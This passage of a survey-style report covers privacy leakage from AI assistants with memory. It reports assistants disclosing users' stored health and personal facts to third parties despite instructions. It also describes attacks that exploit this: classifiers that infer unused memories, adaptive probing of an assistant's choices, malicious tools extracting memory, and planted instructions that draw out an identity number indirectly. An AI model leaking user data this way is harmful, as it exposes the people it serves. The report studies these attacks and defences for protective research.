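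Commercial products can also leak memories. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave five assistants the details of invented people with 83 personal attributes each, then had Gemini send emails to third parties. Gemini leaked remembered attributes at a rate of 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 appeared at least once, including a miscarriage and heavy drinking. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked less, at about 10%. The researchers call this a proof of concept and list it in their threat model as an example of content crafted by an attacker, so the rate for ordinary emails could be much lower.

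### Facts that become sensitive in combination

Notes in a memory store can together reveal something that no single note contains. One of Ines's notes might give the date of an appointment, another its booking code, and a third might record that the code stands for an epilepsy clinic.

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 cases like this. Each person's conversations linked them to a sensitive service, a place and a date only when read together. The assistant then had to do an ordinary task that did not require the link, such as writing to a letting agent about a changed payment date.

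The assistant stated the complete link in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, despite an instruction not to volunteer private facts. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it received the full conversations. A case counted only if at least two of three answers revealed the link, so these figures exclude one-off slips.

### Inferring a memory the text never mentions

These benchmarks look for facts that the text states. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can tell that a memory was in the prompt even when the answer doesn't mention it. This is membership inference applied to a prompt instead of a training set. Their test has three steps:

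1. The attacker asks the same model for many messages, some with a particular memory in the prompt and some without it.
2. The attacker trains a small language model to tell the two groups apart.
3. The trained classifier reads a new message and estimates whether the memory was in its prompt.

The researchers took 15 memories from one CIMemories profile, put random selections of them in the prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write messages for the benchmark's tasks. For comparison, a second model looked only for memories stated in the messages.

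| Method | Memories correctly detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Model looking for stated memories | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

When the researchers made the classifier more cautious, it detected 14.0% of the memories and raised false alarms 2.4% of the time.

In one example, the assistant emailed a performance review committee about changes in a person's productivity. The prompt included the memory that this person had read two books about adoption. The email did not mention books or adoption, but the classifier still detected the memory.

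This is possible because the model computes its activations from everything in the prompt, so an unused note can still affect an answer's length, layout or choice of words. In a separate experiment that isolated some of these effects, researchers told six models to keep a single digit secret, gave them real users' requests, and removed every digit from the answers. For every model, they could still recover the secret digit better than chance from at least one of the answers' length, style and meaning. With Claude Opus 4.6, they were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

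One email would be weak evidence for Ines's manager. The classifier was twice as likely to report a memory when it was present as when it was absent, so a positive result would raise a 1% suspicion to about 2%, or to about 5.6% at the more cautious setting.

The attack was also easier in the experiment than it would be in a real workplace. The classifier had trained on messages made from the same person's 15 memories, while a manager would have to guess what else was in Ines's notes. The experiment used only one profile and one model, so it shows that unused memories can leave a detectable trace, but not how often this would happen with other people or assistants.

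### What the assistant's choices reveal

The choices an assistant makes when acting for Ines can reveal more about her than its wording does. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a service provider. The attacker sends ordinary requests and never asks about the user.

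The attacker looks for choices the assistant made that the request didn't specify. If the assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian, or the area may simply have good vegetarian restaurants. A later request about catering helps the attacker tell which explanation is right. The attacker accepts a conclusion only if it fits the assistant's choices and no later choice contradicts it.

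A colleague planning a work trip could learn about Ines in the same way. Her assistant might turn down an overnight flight, then an early start, then a late dinner. Each choice is unremarkable, but together they suggest that she needs regular sleep.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 16,323 interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of the attacker's conclusions that were right with the share of the user's facts that the attacker found. The method scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier attacks. Most of the improvement came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. On a smaller, balanced set of tests, the method scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281.

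The researchers then tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 stored facts for each service. With at most three requests, their method scored an average of 0.500 and the best earlier attack scored 0.180, although the difference was not clear on Google's service. They had first confirmed that the service had kept each fact, so the scores measure how easily an attacker can infer a stored fact, not how much these services store.

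The chosen benchmarks also help the attacker, because facts about the user can affect the answers. But a useful assistant has to handle many such situations, and a colleague could easily send Ines's assistant 16 requests over a few months.

### Connected tools

An assistant often passes information to other software, such as a calendar or a booking service. A booking service may need the times when Ines is free, but not the fact that she has a neurology appointment at another time. Keeping the assistant's memory of her separate from other users' data does not control what her own assistant sends to other software.

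In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in simulations that a malicious tool could extract much of a user's memory despite this isolation. With agents based on GPT-5-mini, the tool obtained 80.0% of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. The higher figure is close to a worst case, because most tools run only occasionally.

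### Giving the assistant less to share

Yang and colleagues tested five defences on two of their memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT. The table shows how often the assistant revealed the sensitive link and how often it completed the task.

| Defence | A-Mem: link revealed | A-Mem: task completed | MemGPT: link revealed | MemGPT: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
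| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Removing clues that connect records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Masking stopped the leak but reduced the number of completed tasks by about three-quarters with A-Mem. Retrieving only one record reduced it by a third. Retrieving one record also looks safer in this test than it would be for Ines, because the researchers had spread each secret over several conversations. If one note says she has epilepsy, retrieving that note is enough to reveal it.

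Removing names and other clues that connect records roughly doubled how often the assistant refused all or part of a request. It also made answers less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the records.

Telling the model to share only what the task needs is the easiest defence, but it is unreliable. On CIMemories, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also omit more of the necessary facts. Fairoze and colleagues found that a forceful instruction can increase leakage. When they told Claude Opus 4.6 to protect a two-digit number, their classifier recovered 5% of the digits after a one-line instruction and 64% after a long formal policy, compared with 10% for guessing. The model seems to avoid the number so consistently that the classifier can infer it from its absence. This result is for numbers and may not apply to a fact such as an illness.

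Training may work better than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a 4-billion-parameter model's violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. But a model that shares almost nothing will also have a low violation rate, so completeness matters too.

### Separating memories by purpose

Another option is to sort Ines's notes into groups, such as health, work and money. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried this with seven models on *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes tests of whether memories from one part of life affect answers about another.

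With an ordinary list of memories, this happened in 56.2% of tests on average. The rate fell by 8.8 percentage points when a model sorted the same memories under headings and could add new headings where needed. The models also failed to use a helpful memory slightly less often, in 20.7% of tests instead of 23.3%.

This improvement is free but small, because the headings only organise the prompt. The model still reads every note, and an observer may still be able to infer notes the answer doesn't mention.

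Leaving notes out protects them better but makes the assistant less helpful. When the system included only memories that closely matched the request, leakage fell to 24.4%, but the models failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of tests. Similarly, a system that opened only Ines's work notes would keep her epilepsy out of messages to her manager, but it would also fail to consider it when she asked whether to accept a job with night shifts.

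### Asking the user first

If Ines read each message before the assistant sent it, she would notice a sentence about her neurologist and could delete it. She would be much less likely to notice that the assistant had avoided late evenings in five separate messages, and she couldn't see the statistical traces that Fairoze and colleagues' classifier uses.

Jarin and colleagues recommend asking for consent, or a password or PIN, before an assistant uses high-risk memories. They did not test whether this works, and none of the studies here measures how many leaks people catch or how much time approval takes.

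People also need to know what the assistant remembers. When Jarin and colleagues asked the five assistants about specific attributes, the answers revealed more than the visible memory pages did, by an average of 21.2 percentage points. Some attributes were still recoverable after the researchers deleted all memories and chats, at average rates across their tests of 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. This ranking is uncertain because they used only two invented people, and Copilot's rate for direct questions varied from 1.9% to 23.8% depending on how they had introduced the information.

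### Filtering what comes out

In Yang and colleagues' tests, filtering the finished answer worked best. A second model read each answer, deleted inappropriate passages and blocked the answer if necessary. Task completion rose because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Completion did not improve on tasks judged by their content.

The researchers also gave the filter the rules for what the assistant could share in each task, which a real filter may not have. For Ines's messages, the software would have to infer these rules or ask her.

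A filter can miss information that an assistant reveals in another form. Fairoze and colleagues planted instructions that made a simulated personal assistant reveal a nine-digit identity number indirectly. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model revealed it when asked directly. Claude nearly always wrote out the number as well, so a simple filter could have caught it, but Gemini never wrote it out.

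Filtering is hardest when the assistant's choices reveal the information. Li and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack, again with up to 16 follow-up requests. PrivacyChecker checks whether each answer is appropriate to share. The theory-of-mind defence checks how the recipient could use the answer. Counterfactual control compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without its memory of the user, and withholds choices that reveal too much.

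| Defence | Attacker's average F1 | Multiple choice | Assistant tasks | Tool use | Questions about long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.664 | 0.273 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.682 | 0.236 | 0.390 | 0.404 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.482 | 0.155 | 0.356 | 0.288 |

The last four columns show how well the assistant did its work, and higher is better. PrivacyChecker reduced the attacker's success to about 65% of its level without a defence, and the theory-of-mind defence reduced it to about 90%. Counterfactual control protected the user best, but its task scores were 9% to 34% lower than those of the theory-of-mind defence. If counterfactual control stopped Ines's assistant from declining late dinners, her colleagues would learn less about her, but she would have to decline the invitations herself.

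### Adapters, codes and steering vectors

In the controlled experiments, the model received its memories in the prompt, as text or structured notes. Vendors don't disclose exactly how memory works in their commercial products. None of the studies tested a personal adapter, an eight-number code or a style vector, so applying their results to those designs takes some guesswork.

Li and colleagues' attack seems the most likely to carry over because it uses only the assistant's choices, so it should work against any user state that changes those choices consistently. Fairoze and colleagues' method could also carry over, but the attacker would need examples made with and without the fact in question. For adapters, that would mean training many on invented histories. Style vectors take much less work to make, and Goel and colleagues have already used a steered model's answers to identify a name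 in the examples used to make its steering vector.

Adapters and steering vectors probably leak exact facts less often, because they are poor at storing details such as a case number. An adapter might cause a different problem when the assistant also uses retrieval. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model worse at holding back memories, so that it might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Training an adapter on one person's letters might have the same effect, though the study did not test personal adapters.

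A good imitation of Ines's style could reveal her identity. If she asked the assistant to write an anonymous complaint about her employer, her manager might recognise her short sentences. She would be safer with personalisation switched off for that complaint.
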